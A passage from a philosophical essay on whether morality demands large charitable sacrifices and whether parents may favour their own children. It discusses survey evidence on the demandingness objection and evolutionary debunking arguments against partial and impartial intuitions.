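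Kagan is right to ask for a reason, but defenders of permissions can ask the same of him. He presumably relies on judgements too, such as that suffering is bad and that a stranger's suffering matters as much as his own. If intuitions can support these premises, the intuition that Tubman did nothing wrong by resting between journeys deserves some weight against his conclusion.

Singer also considers the practical worry that people who hear they must give away nearly everything may give up on morality altogether. He thinks this unlikely, because what people are willing to do depends heavily on what others around them do and expect. A proposal to give away half one's income sounds absurd in a society that admires a rich man for giving 5%, but it might sound stingy in a society that holds that nobody should have more than enough while others have too little. He also points out that the worry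 concerns only what we should require of others, so a parent can't use it to decide what she herself ought to give.

Other defenders of large donations deny that giving is very demanding for the rich. How demanding it is depends largely on what we measure the sacrifice against. If we start from what people now own, giving away $40,000 is a loss to the donor. But Sobel notes Thomas Nagel's point that the situations of rich and poor are symmetrical if we compare possible outcomes instead. The donor would be $40,000 worse off if she gave, and eight other people would be dead if she didn't. This comparison gives us no reason to treat her present income as the neutral starting point, unless she has a right to it that outweighs their need.

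The argument is strongest for the very rich. A mother who earns $600,000 could give away nine tenths of it, save about 108 lives a year, and live on $60,000, which few people would call a hardship. She could still pay for her daughter's piano lessons. But the money for the lessons would do far more for a child with malaria than for her daughter, so if she may stop giving at that point, the reason can't be that one more gift would do little good.

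## Surveys of whether people find the demands unreasonable

The demandingness objection relies on the intuition that morality can't require people to give up most of what they care about. Philosophers usually assume that nearly everyone shares it and argue about what it proves. In *Consequentialism and Its Demands: A Representative Study*, Tanyi and Bruder (2014) tested that assumption on 1,001 German adults.

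### Jackets and holidays

Tanyi and Bruder recruited people aged 18 to 91 online and matched them to the German population by gender, age and schooling. Each participant read eight short stories that posed a choice between the act consequentialism supposedly requires and one that serves their own interests. In one story, a freezing homeless person asks you for money to buy a warm jacket. You have no cash, so you consider giving them your own jacket. In another, you inherit just enough money for a long holiday, and a trustworthy charity asks for some of it to buy medicine for deadly diseases in Africa.

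Tanyi and Bruder varied how much money and how much personal sacrifice each story involved. The jacket had cost either €30 or €180, and it was either nothing special or an old favourite. The charity wanted either a small part of the inheritance or all of it, and in some versions the participant had long dreamed of the trip. After each story, participants said what they would do, what was "overall" the thing to do, and what morality demanded. The second question mattered most, because the researchers wanted to know what people thought they had most reason to do, all things considered.

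The main analysis excluded two stories because very few people favoured the self-interested choice in them. One was about standing up for foreign colleagues who face discrimination, and the other was about recommending a factory that would pollute scarce groundwater in Ethiopia. Excluding them raised the average rate of refusal, which made the objection look more popular.

More people thought they should refuse when either cost was higher. But even when both were high, fewer than 55% said so on average across the other six stories. Tanyi and Bruder argue that if the intuition were as common as philosophers assume, an overwhelming majority should have refused. They point out that other studies of intuitions have found agreement of around 90%.

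The inheritance story may understate the effect of cost. You lose the holiday whether the charity asks for a small part of the money or all of it, but with all of it the charity can treat many more people. The higher-cost version therefore also gives you a stronger reason to donate.

Schooling made little difference. People who had gone to a *Hauptschule*, a German secondary school that ends after nine years, favoured refusing 44.9% of the time, compared with about 40% for people with more schooling. Tanyi and Bruder had predicted a difference because they thought consequentialist judgements required more reflection. Income could also explain the small gap, since people who leave school early probably earn less on average and would find it harder to replace a jacket.

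### Demanded by morality, but not decisive

When the sacrifice was largest, fewer than 29% of participants thought both that they should refuse and that morality did not demand it. Nearly half of those who thought they should refuse therefore believed that morality demanded the sacrifice.

Tanyi and Bruder count only the 29% as clearly supporting the objection. A woman who thinks morality requires her to give away her favourite jacket, but that all things considered she should keep it, agrees with consequentialism about what morality demands and questions only morality's authority.

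This count may be too strict, because participants had to say that morality demanded either giving the jacket away or keeping it. Most critics of consequentialism believe in options, so they would say that morality demands neither, because giving the jacket away is good but keeping it is permissible. The questionnaire didn't offer that answer. Some participants who held this view may have chosen "keep the jacket" to mean that morality didn't demand giving it away. Others may have chosen "give the jacket away" because it sounded more moral, and Tanyi and Bruder would have counted them as accepting the demand.

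The question about "the thing to do" has a similar problem, since someone may say that giving away the jacket is the thing to do without thinking that people who keep their jackets do wrong.

The answers do contain some evidence of options. Participants were slightly less likely to say that morality demanded the sacrifice when they had more to lose. Tanyi and Bruder designed the stories so that consequentialism always required the sacrifice, so a consistent consequentialist would have given the same answer in every version. Some participants apparently thought that a large enough personal loss could cancel a duty.

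### A hundred euros for vaccines

Bruder and Tanyi report similar results from smaller studies at German universities. In the first, 143 students and staff read stories like those about the jacket and the holiday. Even when the sacrifice was greatest, fewer than half on average favoured refusing. The highest figure for any story was 63%, for one in which participants had to give up a large inheritance. The money would have bought the house they had wanted since childhood and made them financially secure in old age.

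The second study used real money. The researchers asked 357 people to divide €100 between themselves and a UNICEF vaccination programme, and promised to carry out the decision of one participant chosen at random. To make the money more tempting, they had half the participants list three ways they could spend it, while the others thought about what they could do with a piece of paper. They also led half the participants to believe that they had earned the chance to divide the money because they had correctly estimated the number of dots in some pictures.

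Participants who had both listed ways to spend the money and "earned" it said they would keep €67.50 on average, but that they should keep slightly less than €60. When the researchers asked all participants what morality required, the average answer was to keep only about €26.

Bruder and Tanyi treat the average of less than €60 as further evidence that few people share the intuition. But an average amount of money doesn't show how many participants share it. Strict utilitarianism presumably requires giving the full €100, since vaccines for poor children would almost certainly do more good than anything a German student would buy. If every participant had thought they should keep exactly €60, the average would have been about the same, yet all of them would have rejected that requirement.

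The €26 is better evidence for Bruder and Tanyi's conclusion. Participants could name any amount, so someone who thought morality required nothing could have said so. On average, they thought morality required them to give away about three quarters of the money. They might have named a smaller share if the money had come out of their wages, and each had less than a 0.3% chance of having to carry out the decision.

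### Thirty years in a poor country

Giving away a jacket or a holiday is a single sacrifice. Some of the other stories in the representative survey involve larger sacrifices. In one, a lawyer will lose her job if she defends a South American tribe for free. But none of the stories involves a new demand as soon as the last one is met, which is the situation of someone who could always save another life by giving more.

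Bruder and Tanyi partly addressed this gap by asking another 265 students and staff about six cases from philosophers' discussions of the objection. The table shows the percentage who chose the self-interested answer to each question.

| Sacrifice | What I would do | The thing to do | What morality demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give all the money you have to disaster victims | 96% | 79% | 59% |
| Spend 30 years working with destitute people abroad | 94% | 58% | 40% |
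| Take an unfulfilling banking job and donate all your earnings | 72% | 64% | 56% |
| Do voluntary work whenever you have free time | 90% | 62% | 34% |
| Go back into a fire for a second child and suffer third-degree burns | 30% | 22% | 8% |
| Give every spare pound to charity instead of buying chocolate | 41% | 17% | 10% |

These results are much more favourable to the objection than those of the representative survey. In four of the six cases, most participants thought the thing to do was to refuse, and 79% thought so about giving away all their money. Bruder and Tanyi reply that consequentialism might not require people to give away everything, since that could threaten their survival. That is a good reason to change the case so that the donor keeps enough to live on.

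They also suggest that most people have the intuition only in rather unusual situations. But the woman who should give away $40,000 of her $60,000 income is in an ordinary situation.

People's answers also seem to depend on whether the story draws attention to the total sacrifice. Only 17% rejected giving up every spare pound, perhaps because respondents compared one bar of chocolate with a sick child and ignored the later pounds. The story about voluntary work also describes a small, repeated sacrifice, but it includes a warning that people will never have time for themselves again, and 62% thought they should refuse. So we can't assume that people who would forgo the chocolate accept a lifetime of giving.

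### How much should the well-off give?

Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people to name an amount. In *Passing the buck to the wealthier*, Berman, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2020) asked 505 Americans to imagine having a household income of $50,000 and say how much it would be morally appropriate to give to charity each year. Their fitted trend implies that someone who actually earned $50,000 would typically say about $210, while someone who earned $10,000 would say about $450. Even the larger amount is less than 1% of the imagined income.

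In another study, 1,022 people said what percentage of income others should give. Participants who earned less expected others to give more. For every $10,000 less they earned, they thought someone on $100,000 should give another 1.2% of that $100,000. A participant on $20,000 would ask that person for about $9,600 a year more than a participant who also earned $100,000 would. The answers imply much larger donations than those in the first study, perhaps because people are more generous when they answer in percentages.

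Berman and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much spare money people think others have. Low earners expect they would have plenty to spare on a higher income, but people with that income report that they don't, and think the duty falls on those who earn more than they do.

Whether money counts as spare also depends on what people have set it aside for. In a third study, participants read about Mike and Mary, a couple who save $12,000 a year. When $10,000 of this went into a retirement fund, participants thought on average that the couple should give $866 to charity. When only $2,000 did, the average was $1,171, although the couple's income and spending were the same. Parents who put money into a university fund might seem to have less to give for the same reason, though Berman and colleagues did not test this.

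These amounts are far below what Singer's strong principle requires. But Berman and colleagues asked what was appropriate or what people should give, and someone might recommend $210 without thinking it wrong to give less. Ratings of moral goodness don't settle what is required either. *Professors on morality of voting* (2009), a blog post about a survey of philosophers and other professors, reports average ratings of 7.36 for giving a tenth of one's income to charity and 7.37 for voting regularly, on a scale where 5 is neutral and 9 is very morally good. The professors evidently thought well of giving a tenth, but they could have considered it either a duty or good but optional.

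A German student project came closer to asking about a large sacrifice that is clearly a matter of duty. *Teaching Experimental Philosophy to Beginners (Part 3)* (Bauer 2025) describes the project, in which Bastian Göbbels and Marina Hinkel told 630 people about a child who would die without a new kidney. Participants could save the child by donating either a kidney or a third of their income for two years. More people said they would give the kidney than the money. Participants were less willing to help a child in a distant country than one in their own federal state, but knowing the child made no clear difference. Göbbels and Hinkel also asked whether someone in this situation *should* donate, but the post reports only what participants said they would do.

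### Replacing the holiday with a daughter

In the German studies, the stories involve participants giving up their own jackets, holidays and evenings. None involves a choice between their own child and strangers. The answers therefore bear on the complaint that morality is too demanding of the agent, but not on whether people think parents ought to put their children first.

In *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, Kahane and his collaborators found that judgements about making sacrifices for distant strangers formed a separate group from judgements about favouring family or country over the greater good. People with more psychopathic traits were more inclined to dismiss duties to strangers but less inclined to put family and country first. Someone who gladly gives her holiday money to strangers might therefore still refuse to give them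 her daughter's savings, while someone who selfishly keeps the money might also care little about his family.

Partiality may be more popular than the demandingness objection. About four fifths of those who read about Susan's winnings thought she should spend them on her grandson, while fewer than 55% of Tanyi and Bruder's participants favoured refusing a sacrifice, even when it was largest. This is weak evidence, because the countries, stories and questions all differed. To compare the two properly, researchers could keep the inheritance story and give some participants a version in which the money would pay for a daughter's education instead of a holiday. They should also ask whether donating the money would be wrong, to find out whether people think the mother owes her daughter the money.

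### If only half the public agrees

Tanyi and Bruder argue that an intuition is more likely to be correct if more people share it, so critics of consequentialism should be less confident when only about half do. They don't claim that this refutes the demandingness objection.

That is reasonable up to a point. If I think Joe may keep his second kidney, and half of the sensible people I know think he must give it to Sally, I should wonder whether I have missed something. But the other half would have the same reason to doubt their own view. An even split would weaken both sides' appeal to common opinion, but it would not make consequentialism any more likely to be true.

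The weight the answers deserve also depends on whether they express intuitions. A participant might tick "give the jacket away" because it seems obviously right, or because she has worked out that a decent person would say so. *Consequentialist Demands, Intuitions and Experimental Methodology*, a later paper on how to test the objection, proposes seven signs of a moral intuition, including that it comes spontaneously and is stable. A single answer to an online questionnaire can't show that a judgement has these features.

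The later paper also focuses on a different version of the objection than the 2014 survey did, namely that consequentialism is wrong about what people are *morally* required to do. This makes the question about what morality demands more important than the one about the thing to do. In the six philosophers' cases, most participants sided with the objection on the question about morality only when they had to give away all their money or spend their working lives in an unfulfilling job for charity. But that question had no answer for believers in options, so actual support for the objection could be considerably higher.

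## Whether the origin of these intuitions undermines them

Even an intuition that nearly everyone shares is poor evidence if people have it for reasons unconnected with its truth. Some utilitarians think this applies to the intuition that parents should put their own children first. They argue that people have it because ancestors who favored their own children left more descendants, which is no reason to think it is correct.

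### What kin selection explains

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when a gene that makes animals help their relatives will spread. The condition, which biologists call Hamilton's rule, is

rb > c

where c is what the helper loses, b is what the relative gains, and r is how closely the two are related, from 0 for strangers to one half for parent and child. Biologists measure b and c in expected offspring, not in happiness.

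Suppose a woman in a prehistoric band has some meat. If she eats it, she can expect to have 0.2 more surviving children. If she gives it to her small daughter, the daughter is more likely to grow up and can expect to have 0.5 more children of her own. Since r is 0.5 for a daughter, rb is 0.25, which is more than 0.2, so a gene for sharing with daughters would spread. For a niece, r is 0.25 and rb is only 0.125, so a gene for giving her the meat would die out. For a stranger, r is zero, so rb is zero no matter how much the meat would help.

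Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, quotes David Hume's remark that people naturally love their children most, then their nephews, then their cousins, and strangers least. Hume thought people's sense of duty followed the same order. Although he wrote two centuries before Hamilton, his order matches the coefficient of relatedness (r), which is 0.5 for children, 0.25 for nephews, 0.125 for cousins and 0 for strangers. Hamilton's rule also fits the finding that people are less willing to turn a trolley towards a relative than towards a stranger, although the degree of relatedness mattered less than the rule predicts.

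The rule does not predict that parents will love adopted children, since r is zero if parent and child are unrelated. Biologists can explain this love by adding that people can't see genes and so respond to cues, such as having cared for a child since infancy. An adopted baby provides the same cues. The explanation is plausible, but it means the feeling follows care and not shared genes. People's judgements of everyday failings also follow care and not shared genes, at least in the experiments by Earp and colleagues.

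The rule also doesn't explain why anyone should look after a mother with severe Alzheimer's disease, who will have no more children and can't help with her grandchildren. And if people valued others only by relatedness, they wouldn't care about strangers at all, yet hardly any parent would let a stranger die so that their child could have piano lessons. Singer traces some concern for non-relatives to reciprocity. For example, monkeys pick parasites off one another and may attack those that don't return the favour. The partner-choice hypothesis is a similar kind of explanation.

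All of this concerns feelings and behaviour, and explaining a belief about duty takes a further step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* suggests that an evolved tendency to favour kin may have helped to shape "family first" norms, which people then learn from their culture. It adds that people may hold some moral beliefs because they understand good reasons for them.

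### The debunking argument

The argument against partial intuitions has four steps:

1. People judge that parents should put their own children first because natural selection favoured a tendency to help kin.
2. It would have favoured that tendency whether or not the judgement was true.
3. If people would make a judgement whether or not it was true, their making it is no evidence that it is true.
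4. Therefore the intuition about parents is no evidence for partiality, or against utilitarianism.

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, stresses that such an argument can show only that people lack justification for a belief, not that the belief is false. A compass next to a magnet may happen to point north, but a hiker who discovers the magnet should stop relying on the compass. Someone who accepts the argument could still believe in special obligations if they found another reason to.

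In 2005 Singer mainly criticized the refusal to push a man off a footbridge. For most of human history people could kill only at close quarters, by hitting or strangling, so they evolved a strong aversion to killing that way but none to pulling levers. Singer thinks it doesn't matter morally whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago. He also holds that evolution explains duties to kin without justifying them. But the first explanation is of a constraint and the second is of a special obligation, so either could be wrong even if the other is right.

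Singer exempts the judgement that five deaths are worse than one. He argues that natural selection gave people no general love of humanity, so this judgement is more like a "rational intuition". He cited Greene's early finding that people were slower to approve of the push than to reject it, but that finding has not held up. The experiments by Capraro and colleagues also fit his view poorly, because people told to rely on reason endorsed impartial beneficence no more than people told to rely on emotion or intuition.

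de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, developed the exemption to solve a problem that had defeated Sidgwick. He thought it equally rational to pursue one's own good and to pursue everyone's, and could not say what to do when the two conflict. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that evolution explains the appeal of self-interest and of partiality, but not that of universal benevolence, the principle that one individual's good matters no more than another's. Evolution did give people a general ability to reason, because reasoning helps them survive. They can use it to discover truths that don't help them survive, as mathematicians do.

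Greene's version relies less on evolution. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, he argued that deontology, the kind of ethics that emphasises moral rules, is largely a rationalisation of emotional reactions. Greene (2010), in *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker*, an unfinished reply to a critic, sets out the reasoning more carefully. Suppose research shows that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions. If race ought to be irrelevant, then some of those decisions are unfair. This conclusion depends on both the research and the moral premise.

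Greene applies this pattern to the footbridge dilemma. He and his colleagues asked separate groups of people whether it was acceptable to send the man to his death in different ways:

| How the agent sends the man off the bridge | Acceptable |
|---|---|
| Pushes him by hand | 31% |
| Pushes him with a pole | 33% |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch on the bridge | 59% |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch elsewhere | 63% |

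People's judgements of an act depend heavily on whether the person doing it uses their own muscles, though nearly everyone agrees that this should not matter. Greene concludes that these judgements are at least somewhat unreliable.

According to the summary in Dale (2020), *Neurons and normativity*, Greene (2014) also argues in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* that people facing unfamiliar problems should trust conscious reasoning over automatic emotion, and that consequentialist judgements come from conscious reasoning. Dale criticises the notion of unfamiliarity used in this argument. Even if the notion is sound, the argument might support a mother's intuition that she must feed her daughter, but not her intuition that she may ignore other people's children. Few problems are more familiar than how to look after one's own child, while saving a stranger's life on another continent by bank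 transfer is very new.

### Intuitions about demands

Braddock gives a debunking argument against the intuition that morality can't require so much. He argues that the known causes of such intuitions are unreliable, and that any other causes probably wouldn't make the intuitions reliable either.

Self-interest can explain some of the resistance to Singer's conclusion, but probably not all of it. Berman and colleagues found that the more people earned, the less they thought someone earning $100,000 should give. But low earners, who had nothing to lose by asking that person for most of the money, still asked for far less than Singer would.

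Tedesco uses the research on trolley dilemmas to decide whether proponents of the demandingness objection must defend an assumption behind it. The objection assumes that a sacrifice a theory requires (Joe's kidney) matters more than a death a theory permits (Sally's). Kagan thinks philosophers must justify such distinctions and not leave them "dangling". Hooker replies that justifications have to end somewhere, and that some intuitions are credible without supporting arguments. Tedesco thinks this would be a stalemate if we knew nothing about where intuitions come from. But many seem to be left over from our evolutionary past, so he sides with Kagan and asks the objection's proponents to defend the distinction.

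His conclusion is reasonable, but the research he cites concerns pushing people and pulling levers. It does not show that the distinction between requiring a sacrifice and permitting a death has a similar source. At most it is a general reason for caution, which also applies to utilitarians' intuitions.

### Is suffering bad?

Utilitarians' belief that suffering is bad has an even more obvious evolutionary explanation than partiality does. The philosopher Sharon Street gives the example of a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking, which would be unlikely to survive and reproduce. Kahane argues that if an evolutionary origin disqualifies an intuition, it also disqualifies the belief that suffering is bad. Universal benevolence, the principle that everyone's good counts equally, might escape this argument, but it would be useless to someone with no idea what is good for anyone.

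De Lazari-Radek and Singer recognise the problem, but reply that if evolution can explain every theory of well-being, no theory gains an advantage over the others. Kahane compares this to a cult whose members disagree about why their leader is great, then learn that they admire him only because someone brainwashed them. Kahane thinks they should not go back to arguing about the leader's merits.

Kahane considers several ways to save the belief that pain is bad and finds that defenders of partiality can use each of them. A utilitarian could say that evolution produced this belief but that reason independently confirms it, and many people would say the same about duties to their children. Or the utilitarian could start from the conviction that pain is bad and infer that evolution happened to lead people to the truth. A parent could just as well start from the conviction that she owes her daughter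 more than she owes a stranger.

Another option is to deny that moral truths exist independently of what people value. Evolution then no longer threatens either belief, since there is no independent truth that people's values could fail to match. But most people value their own children more than other people's, so strict impartiality would be hard to defend.

The utilitarian's best reply may be that a person with a burn can feel that pain is bad, whereas nobody can feel that a daughter has a stronger claim than a stranger. Kahane responds that being aware of what pain is like is different from being aware that it is bad. Utilitarians also hold that the person's pain gives everybody else a reason to help him, and he can't learn that by attending to his burn.

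Street and the philosopher Richard Joyce argue that the debunking argument does not undermine science, even though humans also evolved the ability to do science. Ancestors who were wrong about where the lions were would have died, so natural selection favoured accurate perception, whereas a moral belief could help people leave descendants whether or not it was true. This reply does not protect utilitarianism, however. Joyce concludes that no moral judgement is justified, and Street concludes that we should reject the idea of independent moral truths.

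### Deciding what is irrelevant

Greene's argument avoids this problem because he doesn't treat every evolved judgement as suspect. But he needs a moral premise about which features of a case are morally irrelevant. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, objects that this premise comes from armchair reflection and makes the brain scans redundant. If we already knew that it doesn't matter whether a killing is "up close and personal", we could reject intuitions that depend on this without knowing which part of the brain produced them. Berker adds that deontologists can object, conversely, that utilitarian judgements leave out things that do matter, such as the fact that a benefit to one person doesn't compensate another for a loss.

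Greene's reply partly succeeds. The jury example shows that a conclusion can depend on a moral premise and still need the research, since without that research nobody would know that race was affecting the verdicts. He also argues that he isn't begging the question, because nearly everyone, whatever their theory, accepts that muscular force is morally irrelevant.

The same defence is not available against partiality. The descriptive premise would be that people's judgements depend on whether the person in danger is the agent's own child, which nobody doubts. The moral premise would be that this makes no difference to what the agent should do. Utilitarians and their opponents disagree about exactly that premise. Greene's method may therefore weaken the case for some constraints while barely affecting the case for special obligations.

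His other main example, the taboo against incest, doesn't apply well to parents either. He describes a half-brother and half-sister who fell in love as adults, and supposes that both have been sterilised. If the aversion to incest evolved to prevent genetic disease, it serves no purpose for a couple who can't have children. Parental love still serves a purpose, because small children need someone to look after them. A utilitarian could argue that it serves none when a mother is choosing between piano lessons and malaria nets, but would have to show that a parent's only proper concern is to meet her child's needs.

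### Where impartiality comes from

The origins of impartial intuitions may be just as suspect as those of partial ones. Andes, in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that universal benevolence is as open to debunking as self-interest. Rulers benefit when subjects put the state before their families, and Mozi recommended impartial care partly because he thought it would produce order and a larger population. Preaching love for strangers could help a religion win converts, and professing concern for everyone may make a good impression. These explanations are speculative, but so are many evolutionary explanations of partiality. Kahane warns against trusting confident claims that evolution *can't* explain some belief, especially from people who already hold it.

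In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, Crisp (2025) reports that de Lazari-Radek and Singer point to similar principles of benevolence in Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Buddhist and Hindu thought. If people in such different cultures reached the same principle, perhaps they all saw that it was true. Crisp replies that the principles in these traditions depend on roles and reciprocity, and are very far from the utilitarian one. Mencius, for example, wanted people to love everyone but to love their parents more.

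Crisp does find one utilitarian principle undeniable, which is that there is a reason to produce more happiness, other things being equal. If two acts would involve the same injustice and one would make people happier, any reasonable person would have to see something to be said for that one. But the principle applies only when other things are equal, so a mother can accept it, hold that partiality outweighs the extra happiness, and still buy the piano lessons. Utilitarians need the much stronger claim that only happiness counts, which is not self-evident in the same way.

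### Reasons that don't depend on shared genes

Even if kin selection made parents inclined to favour their children, some of that favouritism may be justified on other grounds. Intelligent beings who hatched from eggs in a public pond and never knew their relatives would not have acquired a bias towards families through kin selection. If they visited Earth, they could still understand that a five-year-old depends on a particular man, that he has led her to expect his care, and that nobody else is ready to replace him. They might well conclude that he must feed her before he feeds a stranger, and they could reach the same conclusion about an adopted child.

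A utilitarian would accept most of these considerations as facts about what does the most good. The disagreement is about what remains after counting all the good and bad effects. Sidgwick thought it was "certainly not" self-evident that parents have a greater duty to their own children than to anyone else whose happiness depends on them just as much. Crisp finds this claim remarkable and suspects that the vast majority of rational people would reject it. The visitors might agree with Sidgwick, since they have never loved a child of their own. It is hard to say whether that makes them better or worse judges without already having a view about partiality.

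### Using intuitions as evidence

If intuitions count as evidence about right and wrong, widespread intuitions in favor of partiality count against utilitarianism. This evidence isn't conclusive, and it doesn't show how much priority parents should give their children, but utilitarians have to explain it or offer stronger evidence for their view.

If intuitions don't count, critics can no longer use partiality against utilitarianism, but utilitarians can't use intuitions to support it either. Sidgwick could not cite the "latent Utilitarianism" of ordinary people, and nobody could cite the Germans who thought they should give up their holiday money. Surveys would show how people think, but not whether they are right. Singer accepts that an ethical theory could reject all our common intuitions and still be better than its rivals. He also admits that the theory would need some other basis, and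 that it is not easy to say what it means for a moral judgement to have a rational basis.

Even then, people might do well to keep trusting their intuitions in daily life. Freiman (2015), in *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition*, describes a taxi driver whose passenger runs off without paying. Pursuing him would cost more than the fare, and letting one cheat go would hardly encourage others, so a driver who calculated the consequences would let him go. If all drivers did this, passengers would soon stop paying. Freiman argues that a utilitarian should therefore want people to believe that cheats really deserve punishment. A utilitarian could say the same about parents' belief in special obligations, but the usefulness of that belief would not show that it is true.

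The philosopher John Rawls proposed reflective equilibrium, a middle course between trusting intuitions and ignoring them. We compare our considered judgements about cases with general principles, and where they conflict we change whichever we have less reason to keep, until they agree. Defenders distinguish a narrow version, which mainly makes our existing judgements consistent, from a wide one, in which we also consider rival theories and evidence about where our judgements came from.

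Suppose a woman believes that everyone's interests count equally, that a father may save his daughter rather than two strangers, and that a mother may buy piano lessons instead of malaria nets. She can't keep all three beliefs unchanged. She becomes less confident in the one about piano lessons when she notices that she pays for some herself and that richer people tend to expect less of the rich. Her belief about the father doesn't serve her own comfort, and she would think the same if the daughter were adopted. After reading about kin selection, she still holds it, though with a little less certainty. She might conclude that parents may give their children priority when something serious is at stake, but not for every advantage. She would then test that principle on other cases, such as school fees.

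Some reasons for distrusting an intuition don't depend on evolutionary theory. Tedesco describes a case by the philosopher Peter Unger, in which you can stop a trolley from killing six people by steering a heavy man on remote-controlled skates into its path. According to Unger, most people approve of doing so if the story also includes two other ways of saving the six, but not if steering the man is the only way. The philosopher Tim Mulgan doubts these results. If people's verdicts on the same act really change like this, at least one verdict must be wrong. Partiality is less vulnerable to this objection, because people have favoured relatives in many differently worded stories.

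Singer objects that reflective equilibrium treats intuitions like observations in science. Scientists try to explain their observations, but a moral theory is meant to guide our actions, not explain our intuitions. He does not object to a version wide enough to let us reject all our ordinary beliefs, but thinks it would be nearly empty. Crisp also rejects the method. Tedesco thinks Singer goes too far, since we can examine intuitions one at a time and keep those that survive. This seems right, because the woman with the three beliefs had to give up one of them and needed a reason to give up that one rather than another.

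But the method doesn't guarantee agreement. Someone who began with the same three beliefs, but was more certain that everyone's interests count equally than that the father may save his daughter, could follow the same steps and end up a utilitarian. Crisp thinks that philosophers who disagree in this way should suspend judgement unless they have good reason to consider themselves better judges than their opponents.
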